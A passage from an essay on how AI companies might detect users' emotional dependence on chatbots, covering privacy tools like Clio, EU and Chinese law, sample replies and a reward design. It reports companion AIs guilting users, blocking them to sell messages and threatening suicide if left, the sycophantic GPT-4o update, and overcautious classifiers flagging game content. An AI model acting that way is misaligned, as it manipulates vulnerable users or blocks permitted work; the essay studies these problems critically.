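| A separate classifier flags conversations | Labels, perhaps with the flagged text | Safety staff, perhaps human reviewers | The wording of each conversation | Patterns that span several conversations |
| A profile tracks the user for months | A history of labels tied to an account | Staff with access, and any court or thief that obtains the file | Frequency, attempts to stop, changes over time | Life away from the chatbot |

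For the innkeeper's player, a judgement within the conversation might be enough, because her remark about sleep is in the brackets. But storing nothing is difficult, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the company logs that reasoning, it also stores inferences such as "the user seems lonely and may be attached to this character". A memory feature could also save that inference as a note and give it back to the model in March. A company that chose this design would have to keep such judgements out of its logs and memory feature, and avoid building a database of them.

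A declared mode gives the user the most control. It is usually discussed as a way to announce fiction, but the player could also use it to ask for help, for instance by telling the assistant to mention the time after midnight. She would then have agreed to the reminder in advance. However, a setting such as "romantic roleplay: on" itself reveals something about a person's private life. It also doesn't help someone who doesn't think they have a problem.

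Using a separate classifier is nearly as private as letting the assistant judge for itself, provided the classifier's flag only shapes the next reply and is then deleted. It is less private if the flag sends the conversation to a reviewer, because a stranger then reads the user's love scene.

A lasting profile helps because some of the best signs of dependence appear only over months. It can also reduce false flags. If our detector's mistakes were independent, it would flag about 90,600 of 1.2 million users on a first check, but only about 850 of them three times in a row. The novelist is unlikely to be on the shorter list. But the company has to keep the earlier flags to know who was flagged three times, so avoiding false flags requires a temporary record on roughly 90,000 people who are fine.

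The company could reduce the harm to privacy by deleting a flag after a month if no other sign followed, or by keeping the whole record on the user's own device. It would then miss slow changes, such as when a character experiment in March has led to a marriage crisis by October. I think that is usually acceptable for a general assistant, where nearly all the flags would be wrong, but harder to accept for a companion app, where long relationships are the product.

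### Keeping people from reading the chats

Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied emotional conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's tool is Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
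3. A model writes a description of each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw chats and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final descriptions. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company's employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research.

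These protections have limits. Anthropic reported that outside auditors failed to identify any user from the data it shared with researchers. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recovered medical details from the chats of invented patients in a local copy of Clio.

Clio couldn't help the innkeeper's player even if its privacy protections were perfect. It might show that a group of users rely on nightly scenes to sleep, but it wouldn't identify them, and it would discard the group if it had only a few members. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. To act for one person, the company has to restore the link to her account, which the research version is designed to hide.

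For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check. Tamkin and colleagues say its results can be traced to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Designated staff can also read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking its rules. In one case, Clio found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit roleplay, and Anthropic removed them for coordinated abuse. Tracing individual accounts to look for emotional dependence would be harder to justify, because the people under review would have broken no rule.

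Keeping chats private also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups ask their own questions about a set of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers saw only categories and percentages. They had practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Nobody could open the conversations to see what had gone wrong. This is a serious problem here because the most likely mistake is to take romantic fiction for real attachment, and someone has to read the text to notice that.

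For OpenAI's study of emotional use, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. No human reviewed the chats, and the study kept only the resulting labels. To see how people changed, the researchers also identified the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode each day and kept anyone who made that list in the study until it ended. Following about 6,000 such people over three months required tying the labels to internal user identifiers. The researchers linked survey answers to the same identifiers, though they say they connected them to no other metadata.

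That is much more private than having staff read the transcripts. Still, one label marked use of the chatbot to relieve loneliness, and the researchers calculated how often each label applied to each user's conversations. A row showing that this label applied to most of one account's chats would be sensitive even if it included no text from them.

Unlike Clio's research version, a system built this way could find the same person again. But the researchers didn't intend their labels to be precise enough for deciding how to treat that person.

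### What European law covers

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The GDPR's definition of health data includes data about mental health.

Inferred information can also count as sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that Article 9 covered the names because readers could infer sexual orientation from them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the article's ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. So a company probably can't avoid Article 9 by calling its label a guess.

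Some labels may be only ordinary personal data. "Uses the assistant every evening" is one, and "lonely" may be another, since loneliness isn't an illness. "Emotionally dependent" is closer to a statement about mental health, and "romantically attached to a male persona" is closer still to a statement about someone's sex life. A label is easier to search, copy and pass on than seven months of story, and using the chats to assess people is a different purpose from answering them, so labeling adds a privacy cost even if the chats already contain the same information.

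The ban is hard to avoid, even with good intentions. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and the innkeeper's player is capable. Explicit consent is the obvious alternative, but someone who fears losing a chatbot may agree to anything that keeps it available. A husband's consent also doesn't cover what he tells the chatbot about his wife.

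The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, but they mostly don't cover text chat. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", such as their face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from this definition but include inferences from the way someone types. A system that detected a tremor in the man's voice as he talked about his sister would count. One that analyzed a transcript of the same words probably wouldn't, even though the words reveal more. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and treats many other uses as high-risk. A company that infers attachment from text would therefore have to worry mainly about the GDPR.

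In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, 5 million euros under the GDPR. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data when the authority issued its order to Replika in 2023, and had no working age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. The case wasn't about a dependence detector, but it illustrates how the goals of data protection can conflict. The authority had worried about the app's effect on children and emotionally fragile people. A company can't give those people special protection without finding out who they are, which means processing more data about everyone.

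### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further in requiring companies to respond to dependence. Its interim measures on human-like interactive AI services were published on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering tools are excluded if they don't offer such interaction. The measures would cover Joss on a companion app, but it is less clear whether they apply when a user brings him to a general assistant.

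The final wording is less intrusive than the draft, at least on paper. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) proposed requiring providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting their privacy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this as an instruction to analyse the user's state of mind. The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains no such general duty.

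| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing users | Assess emotions and degree of dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Signs of overdependence | Show a reminder that the content is AI-generated | Same |
| Clear signs of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the chat and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Intervene with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
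| Who gives emergency details at registration | Minors and older people | Users in general, as a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on chats | Requires separate consent | Requires separate consent for chats that count as sensitive personal information |

Two of these changes reduce privacy. More people now have to name someone the company can call, and chats that don't count as sensitive are less protected from use in training. But users can copy and delete their chat histories, and providers generally can't pass the data to third parties without consent.

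Providers still have an incentive to look for dependence, even though the duty to assess it was removed. They must be able to warn users about overdependence, and they must show the reminder when they find signs of it. A provider could argue that it has no duty to search, but a regulator might then ask how it planned to warn anyone. The measures don't specify a method or mention how to treat fiction.

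The required response to dependence is mild. A notice that the content comes from an AI would briefly irritate the novelist and tell the innkeeper's player something she has known for seven months. A mistaken notice does so little harm that a provider doesn't need a detailed profile to justify sending one. Another reminder, after every two hours of continuous use, depends only on elapsed time and needs no inference about the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules it applies to everyone.

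Calling an emergency contact is a much bigger step, which the measures reserve for cases where a user is clearly in extreme danger or faces a serious financial loss. If a classifier mistook a character's threat to drown herself for the user's own, the call could alarm the user's mother about a fictional danger and reveal that the user had, in a sense, an AI boyfriend.

The penalties seem too small to make a large company monitor everyone. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000, for violations that harm people's lives or health. The authorities can also order a service to stop, which would matter more.

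The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. That could direct help to adults who need it but are overlooked by a rule based on age. It would also require someone to decide which users are mentally vulnerable, and if the provider judged this from their chats, much of the intrusion in the draft would return.

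### Age prediction as a precedent

ChatGPT already treats users differently based on their estimated age. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model uses signals such as the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and how they use ChatGPT over time. ChatGPT applies extra protections, including limits on romantic and sexual roleplay, if the model predicts that someone is a minor or if OpenAI isn't confident about their age.

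An adult romance writer who has a new account and works after school hours could therefore be mistaken for a minor and refused a love scene. She can appeal by taking a selfie for Persona, an outside company that checks identities, but she then gives up more privacy, because she has to share an image of her face to correct a guess based on her habits. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that the model would misclassify some adults, but its announcement gave no error rate, so readers couldn't tell from it how many people would have to do this.

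Still, the appeal works because someone can check her age. No document or selfie can show that the innkeeper's player could stop if she wanted to. If she tells the company that she isn't dependent, she may be right, but many dependent people would say the same.

Attachment labels also go out of date in a way that age labels don't. A person who relied on a chatbot through a bad winter may barely open it by June, while someone who turns 18 stays an adult. If a company stores attachment labels at all, it should let users see and delete them without having to prove anything. This would let some dependent users switch off help they need, but I think that's better than making the innkeeper's player argue with a company about her own feelings.

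China's measures contain a similar imbalance. Providers must identify likely minors, switch them to a special mode and offer them a way to appeal. In City-Yuwa's translation, users whom the provider treats as dependent have only the general complaints procedure.

### Protection and surveillance

The case for monitoring is strongest when nobody else knows what is happening, as alleged in Garcia. A rule against ever monitoring would protect the privacy of people like Sewell even when they need someone to notice that they are in trouble. Many adults have no therapist or parent who might notice, and their conversations with the chatbot may be the only sign that they are in trouble.

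That argument supports looking for immediate danger more than it supports tracking attachment. A threat to someone's life, unlike a fondness for Joss, can justify reading a message that nobody else has seen. A system built to find attachment would also examine many people who are in no danger.

Monitoring can also change what people write. Many people use fiction to try out things they wouldn't say as themselves, like the teenager who found it easier to describe panic through a scene. If users believe that a scene could lead to a note about their mental health, some will write a safer scene or none. They have some reason to worry. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures as harmful. Those classifiers were checking for rule-breaking rather than attachment, but a writer whose game was wrongly flagged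 may not trust the company with a romantic story.

The worst misuse would be commercial. A company with a list of users who can't sleep without a character would also know which customers are unlikely to cancel. It could use the list to decide whom to check on, or whom to message as Joss at eleven at night, saying he misses them. Phang and colleagues ask whether some kinds of users are more susceptible to models that exploit their social and emotional needs, and whether behavioural data alone could identify them. Protecting those users would require that information, but a company could also use it to exploit them.

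The law partly restricts this. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one, and China's measures forbid providers from making users' dependence a goal of the service. But outsiders would find it hard to tell why a message from Joss arrived when it did. The simplest protection is to delete the flag once the assistant has replied, before the people who write the notifications can ask for it.

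## How the assistant should respond in each case

If a company deletes its flag after one reply, that reply has to be good. The line "I love you, don't leave me tonight" needs a different reply in each of the four conversations we started with. The sample replies below are invented, and nobody has tested them on users.

### The novelist and the spreadsheet joker

The novelist wants an opinion on her scene. She has just tried the version in which Peter keeps quiet and hides Helen's car keys, so the assistant might write:

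> The keys are better than the line because Helen can find them. They also make Peter frightening, and until now we've mostly pitied him. If you want us to keep pitying him, he could give them back before she notices.

This reply treats the hidden keys as a fact about Peter. Asking the novelist whether she feels safe at home would be absurd, because nothing she has said about herself suggests she doesn't.

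When the user is joking, the assistant can joke back and help with the formula: "You say that to everyone who fixes your spreadsheets. Row 14 is stored as text, so the total skips it." The laughing emoji shows that the message is a joke, so a paragraph on the nature of AI would be out of place.

Someone who sincerely loves the assistant but has a full life needs a little more care. The assistant could thank them, say that as an AI it can't love them the way a person could, and wish them a good evening with their friends. It shouldn't say it loves them back, and it has no reason to ask whether they are all right.

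### The innkeeper's player

Her remark in brackets was about her own life, so the assistant should answer it in brackets and then carry on with the scene:

> (Sorry, that sounds like a rotten day. Do you want to talk about work, or go back to the attic? And is it usually hard to sleep without these scenes, or is it just because of today?)
>
> Joss turns down the lamp. "The sergeant won't be back before Thursday," he says. "You can sleep."

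The question in brackets is a check-in that she can ignore. The story continues below it, so being honest doesn't end her story for the evening.

Joss's line steers the plot from within the story. It brings the scene to a restful stop, whereas soldiers hammering on the door would keep the user up for another hour. Co-writers make choices like this all the time, so the assistant needs little evidence to justify one. But it shouldn't use the plot to treat her in secret. If Joss, a deserter, starts recommending evening classes, she will notice, and she didn't ask for therapy from him. The assistant also has to ask whether she is sleeping badly, because steering the plot can't reveal that.

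If the user says she slept well at her mother's last week, the assistant should drop the subject and not raise it again the next day. If she says she has stopped answering the phone after nine, it could offer to finish the scenes by half past ten and ask who she used to talk to about work, though she can still say no to both.

A poorly worded check-in can make the user feel blamed. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the chatbot Gackt kept attributing one woman's trouble with her boyfriend to her own emotional patterns and urging her to change. She told Gackt that she didn't need it to rescue her, and later that it seemed to be blaming her. A check-in that began "You may be becoming dependent on me" could easily get the same reaction. A question about sleep is easier to answer and contains no accusation.

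### The man who cancelled on his sister

He is speaking as himself, so the assistant can speak plainly:

> I can talk for a while tonight. I'm an AI, though, so I won't be waiting for you when you close this window, and you don't have to stay for my sake. You said you cancelled on your sister again. Did you not feel up to seeing her, or is talking to me just easier?

The reply doesn't push him away, and it removes one bad reason for staying, guilt towards the chatbot. It also relies only on what he has said. The assistant doesn't know whether his sister is good company. If he misses her, it could help him write her a text. If she spends every visit criticising him, cancelling may have been sensible, and the assistant would do better to ask who else he likes to see.

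Encouraging a user to seek other support works better when the suggestion is specific. The participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study who couldn't afford a therapist took her chatbot's advice to talk to other people, and said it had helped her. But she also said she had good friends and didn't understand how telling them about her problems would help. Helping her work out what to say to one of them might be more useful than repeating "talk to a friend".

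The assistant should also stay warm while saying these things. The woman who treated Alaric as her partner complained that he no longer sent her flowers and poems. A reply that suddenly turned formal could hurt the man in a similar way, even if every sentence were sensible.

### Stronger steps need stronger evidence

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the evidence required should rise with how intrusive a step is and how serious its consequences are. This agrees with the decision rule we worked out earlier, in which a costlier false alarm requires a higher probability of dependence. Here is one way to apply it:

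| Step | What the assistant does | What would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the story | Writes the next scene | The user's request |
| Steer the plot | Lets the scene end somewhere restful | A slight hint, such as a yawn in brackets |
| Check in | Asks one short question outside the story | A worrying remark about the user's own life |
| Speak plainly about being an AI | Says what it is and that it isn't waiting for them | A sincere question, or guilt about leaving it |
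| Encourage other support | Suggests a particular person or service | The user says they are losing sleep, work or people |
| End the roleplay | Explains why and offers to keep talking | Immediate danger, or repeated signs that the story itself is doing damage |

The assistant doesn't have to go through these steps in order. If the innkeeper's player sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person, the assistant should tell her at once that it is an AI. If she writes in brackets that she would rather not wake up tomorrow, the assistant should drop Joss's voice immediately and ask her whether she is thinking about suicide.

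Replika users' reactions suggest that ending a roleplay is the step most likely to hurt a dependent user, so the assistant should explain the decision in its own voice. If Joss just walks out of the inn, the player loses him without knowing why. Unless the danger is immediate, the assistant should also let her write a last scene and keep a copy of the story.

Nguyen and colleagues also match responses to particular behaviours:

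- When a user keeps handing decisions to the AI, it could ask for the user's own judgement before giving a recommendation, or offer several possibilities instead of one answer.
- When a user starts to treat the AI as their only source of support, it could encourage them to consider others.
- When the relationship keeps causing distress, it could remind the user that an AI's behaviour, memory or personality may change.

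The first of these suits the woman who told Gackt she would hold it responsible if her relationship ended badly. Gackt could have asked what she would do if it had no opinion. The same question would only annoy the novelist, who wants a recommendation.

The third proposal seems riskier, because telling someone who already fears losing a character that the character might change could make that fear worse. It would probably be kinder to say this when the person is calm and to include instructions for saving the story. The researchers didn't test any of the three proposals, and they say that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a high-stakes intervention.

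### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

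For the innkeeper's player, being faithful to her intent favours another scene in the attic, while caring for her favours asking about her sleep. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. On that reading, the model may ask about her sleep but may not quietly use Joss to coach her about it.

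Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One example in this passage, a user who might regret sending an angry email, is fairly easy because most people can tell by the morning whether they regret it. The innkeeper's player is a harder case, because they might wake up every morning for seven months still glad of the evening before.

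*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) also summarises the Spec's new section on context. A model shouldn't mention something merely because it remembers it. It should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and when a matter is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. So it could say "you told me these scenes help you sleep", but it shouldn't present "you're lonely" as fact. It also shouldn't bring up her sleep when she wants help with a work email. If she asks why Joss has started turning down the lamp so early, the model should give her a complete and accurate answer, which is another reason not to steer her in secret. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

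OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance is older. In October 2025 the company added a rule to the Spec about respecting real-world ties, which discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A blog post that month gave a sample reply to a user who preferred talking to AI over talking to people, in which ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support. Munmun De Choudhury, who co-supervised the study by Nguyen and colleagues, sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, so the two sets of recommendations aren't entirely independent.

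Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is a good test for these cases. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while also helping them find other sources of it. The constitution doesn't count roleplay as lying when the user has set it up, so Claude can have Joss swear to the sergeant that he is flesh and blood. But Claude must not deny being an AI if the user sincerely asks.

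Anthropic also uses a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide. Fictional scenes centred on suicide or self-harm can trigger it too. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about fiction, because the banner appears outside the story and a novelist can ignore it, but showing a banner about loneliness under every love scene would be much harder to justify.

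An assistant can also be too firm. Anthropic trained its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users, and found that the pushback could sometimes feel excessive. If an assistant questioned the man about his sister every evening, that would probably feel excessive too.

### Sexual content for adults

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over, but its usage policy, updated in September 2025, still prohibits sexually explicit content and erotic chat. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, The Decoder reported that the company planned a "grown-up mode". That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults by December. OpenAI delayed the launch into 2026 and reportedly put it on hold indefinitely that March.

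An adult mode would let the novelist write her love scene without an argument, but it wouldn't help the assistant decide how to answer the innkeeper's player.

### Separating stories from companions

A company could avoid some of these judgements, such as whether a particular user is too attached, by selling stories and companionship as separate products. The story product might have chapters and endings, and its characters would never message users between sessions. The companion product could include time reminders for everyone and give plenty of notice before a personality changed.

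Character.AI did something like this for minors in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s and introduced Stories, in which users pick characters, a genre and a premise, then make choices as the plot unfolds. This format gives teenagers much less opportunity to rely on a character every night, but also less opportunity to mention that something is wrong.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, makes a similar distinction for video games. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which could include a general assistant. It exempts a game character that is limited to replies about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or unrelated topics. If Joss were a character in a game, he would be exempt only if he couldn't answer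 the player's remark about work. The exemption makes sense if the worry is that users will confide in a character, but it also prevents an exempt character from helping a user who confides in it anyway.

For everyone else, SB 243 mostly requires things that don't depend on identifying who is attached:

- Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human.
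- They must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.
- If they know a user is a minor, they must provide a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a similar reminder for adults too.

A separate product for teenagers can still be bad. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media extensively tested OpenAI's version for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas.

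Users also don't always stay within a product's intended purpose. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Six had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. One relationship began when the AI wrote an essay and added thanks to "my human partner" at the end. The user asked what it had written, and it asked whether she would be willing. Separate products would help people who know which one they want, but a general assistant would still need good judgement.

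### Who decides which intimacy is healthy?

Adults may reasonably ask why a company should have any say in what they love. One woman quoted by Voinea and colleagues compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance books, which people enjoy while knowing they aren't true. No one interrupts people reading novels to check on their wellbeing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern overreliance can carry assumptions about how people should seek support or divide their intimacy between humans and machines. They add that this may matter most for people with few other sources of support.

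This is a good argument against refusing romance to adults, and against repeating a check-in after someone has answered it. If the innkeeper's player says she has thought about it and likes her evenings as they are, the assistant should believe her unless she later says something that suggests otherwise.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the product unchanged. A phone company has no business asking a man why he calls his wife five times a day, but it only connects the call. An AI company supplies the companion and can influence how strongly it encourages the user to keep talking. *Tool or Companion* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that design choices suggesting warmth and personality encourage people to treat these systems as human.

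Chen and Hiniker give the most vivid evidence of this. They interviewed each participant for about an hour, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. They found companions that escalated relationships, claimed to need care, and ended nearly every message with another question. Several made it hard to leave:

- A student told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better.
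- A woman who had decided to delete Replika said goodbye to her companion first, and the conversation made her doubt her decision.
- Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her angrily after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.
- When a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion, it said it would kill itself if she left.

Chen and Hiniker call designs like these relationship-based deceptive patterns because they exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product. That claim goes a little further than their evidence. They studied what the companions wrote without examining what the companies intended, and their participants chose which excerpts to share. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have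 been playing the part as written. The study also can't establish how common these behaviors are, since it had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships.

But the effect on a user doesn't depend on whether anyone planned it. The woman who received the suicide threat knew the companion wasn't a real person, and the threat still left her scared to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. If a companion makes it harder to leave, a user's staying is poor evidence that they freely chose to stay.

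A company can fix much of this without deciding whose love is healthy. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users leave gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy, and stop ending every message with a question. These changes limit what the product does and give users more control over the relationship.

They could conflict with fiction if a company applied them to every line of dialogue. A love story would be dull if the deserter accepted every parting gracefully, and the novelist may well want Peter to beg. The assistant can allow this by distinguishing a character's exit from the player's. Joss can plead as much as he likes when the innkeeper puts her hand on the attic door, but when the player types "(off to bed)", the assistant should reply only "(Sleep well.)"

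## Training a model to respond differently

An assistant will answer "(off to bed)" with "(Sleep well.)" only if its training makes that reply more likely than another plea from Joss. Companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. People rate or compare replies from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgments. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. This method is sensible for improving recipes, but a user who wants Joss to stay will probably prefer the reply in which he stays, whether she is enjoying a story or can't bear to be alone.

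### What approval misses

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. The sample contained more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

Users gave well below-average ratings when they seemed to have actually acted against their own values or adopted the AI's judgements, often because they already regretted it. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A thumbs-down can therefore reflect regret, but only if the user feels it before rating the conversation.

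These results concern disempowerment broadly, not romance alone. The researchers measured attachment separately, so we can't conclude that users rate a chatbot more highly for declaring its love. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

A preference model might do better than raw ratings, so the researchers tested one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by ending with a user asking what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew bad replies most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless chose among them. If the preference model had reliably penalised disempowering replies, they would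 have become rarer as it got more replies to choose from. Their frequency changed little, although better replies were available.

Giving users' approval more weight in training can contribute to sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the extra reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

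OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right for the novelist, who will complain if the assistant interrupts her chapter with a lecture. But the man who cancelled on his sister is unlikely to complain that the assistant was too affectionate, so training on ratings tends to reward that mistake.

### A procedure with matched pairs

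A company could instead penalise both mistakes, using conversations in which the model has to tell the two situations apart. The procedure below illustrates this approach but is not a published method.

1. Write the rule. It might tell the assistant to stay inside a love story, to answer what users say about their own lives, and never to suggest that it needs them.
2. Build matched pairs. Each pair is two conversations that share the same romantic text and differ only in whether the user is writing fiction or speaking for themselves.
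3. Sample replies. The model answers each conversation several times. If every answer is bad, there is nothing to reward, so people may first have to write some good ones for it to imitate.
4. Grade each reply for two opposite faults, reinforcing dependence and interrupting fiction. The person who wrote the pair knows which version is the story and can tell the grader, though not the model.
5. Optimise against both faults, by repeatedly adjusting the model so that replies with higher scores become more likely.

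For example, both conversations in a pair could end with "I cancelled on my sister again because I'd rather be here. I love you, don't leave me tonight." In one, the user has asked for help with a short story about a man who falls in love with his assistant, and is writing the man's lines while the model writes the assistant's. In the other, the user asked about risotto at six and has been chatting ever since. The last message is the same in both, so the model has to use the earlier messages to tell them apart.

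A model trained only on pairs like this could learn that fiction always means there is no problem, so a second set should keep the fiction the same and change the user's situation. For example, the user playing the innkeeper could write the same line of dialogue in both versions, but add in only one of them that nothing else gets her to sleep.

### A reward with two penalties

A simple reward for each reply would be

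$$R = Q - aD - bF$$

where $Q$ is the score from an ordinary preference model, $D$ measures how far the reply reinforces dependence, and $F$ measures how far it interrupts fiction without a good reason. All three run from 0 to 1, and the weights $a$ and $b$ set how much each fault matters.

Take the pair about the sister, with both weights set to 1 and some invented scores. A reply that stays in the part ("I'm not going anywhere") gets a $Q$ of 0.9 in the short story. On the real evening it gets 0.8, because the man likes it, but its $D$ is 0.9. A reply that steps outside, explains that it is an AI and asks about the sister gets a $Q$ of 0.6 on the real evening. In the short story its $Q$ is only 0.3, and its $F$ is 0.9. The average rewards over the two conversations are:

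| What the model does | No penalties | Dependence penalty only | Both penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stays in the part | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always steps outside | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Tells the two apart | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without penalties, the model's best strategy is to play along with everyone. Penalising only dependence makes it best to tell romantic fiction apart from dependence, but a model that can't yet do that would do slightly better by breaking off every love story. The second penalty removes the advantage of breaking off every story.

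The exchange with the innkeeper's player shows why the grader should check every reply for both faults. The grader penalizes a reply for dependence if it ignores what she wrote in brackets, and for interruption if it ends the attic scene. A reply can avoid both penalties by answering her in brackets and then continuing the scene.

The weights also determine how likely it must be that the evening is real before the model should step outside the fiction. In this example, the probability must exceed 68%. If the company triples the weight on dependence, the threshold drops to about 38%. Our earlier decision rule involved the same trade-off, but here the company makes it once, during training, for every user.

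The mix of training conversations matters too. In matched pairs, half the users are speaking for themselves, so a model might learn to put the chance of this at 50% whenever it can't tell. With the lower threshold, it would then interrupt every ambiguous love scene. We estimated earlier that severely attached users accounted for between 1 in 6 and 1 in 120 companionship and roleplay conversations on Claude. A company would probably need to add plenty of ordinary romantic fiction to the pairs to keep the model from overestimating how often users are speaking for themselves.

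### What companies have described

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and the replies it did and didn't want. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI retrained the model and measured the results. The work involved more than 170 mental health experts from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Their tasks included writing ideal replies and rating and analysing replies from different models.

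This resembles steps 1, 3 and 4 of our procedure, and the update nearly doubled the model's score on OpenAI's own test of emotional reliance. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the experts' judgements into a reward, or mention any penalty for interrupting a story. The experts also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a reward that treats one expert as correct will partly train the model on that person's taste.

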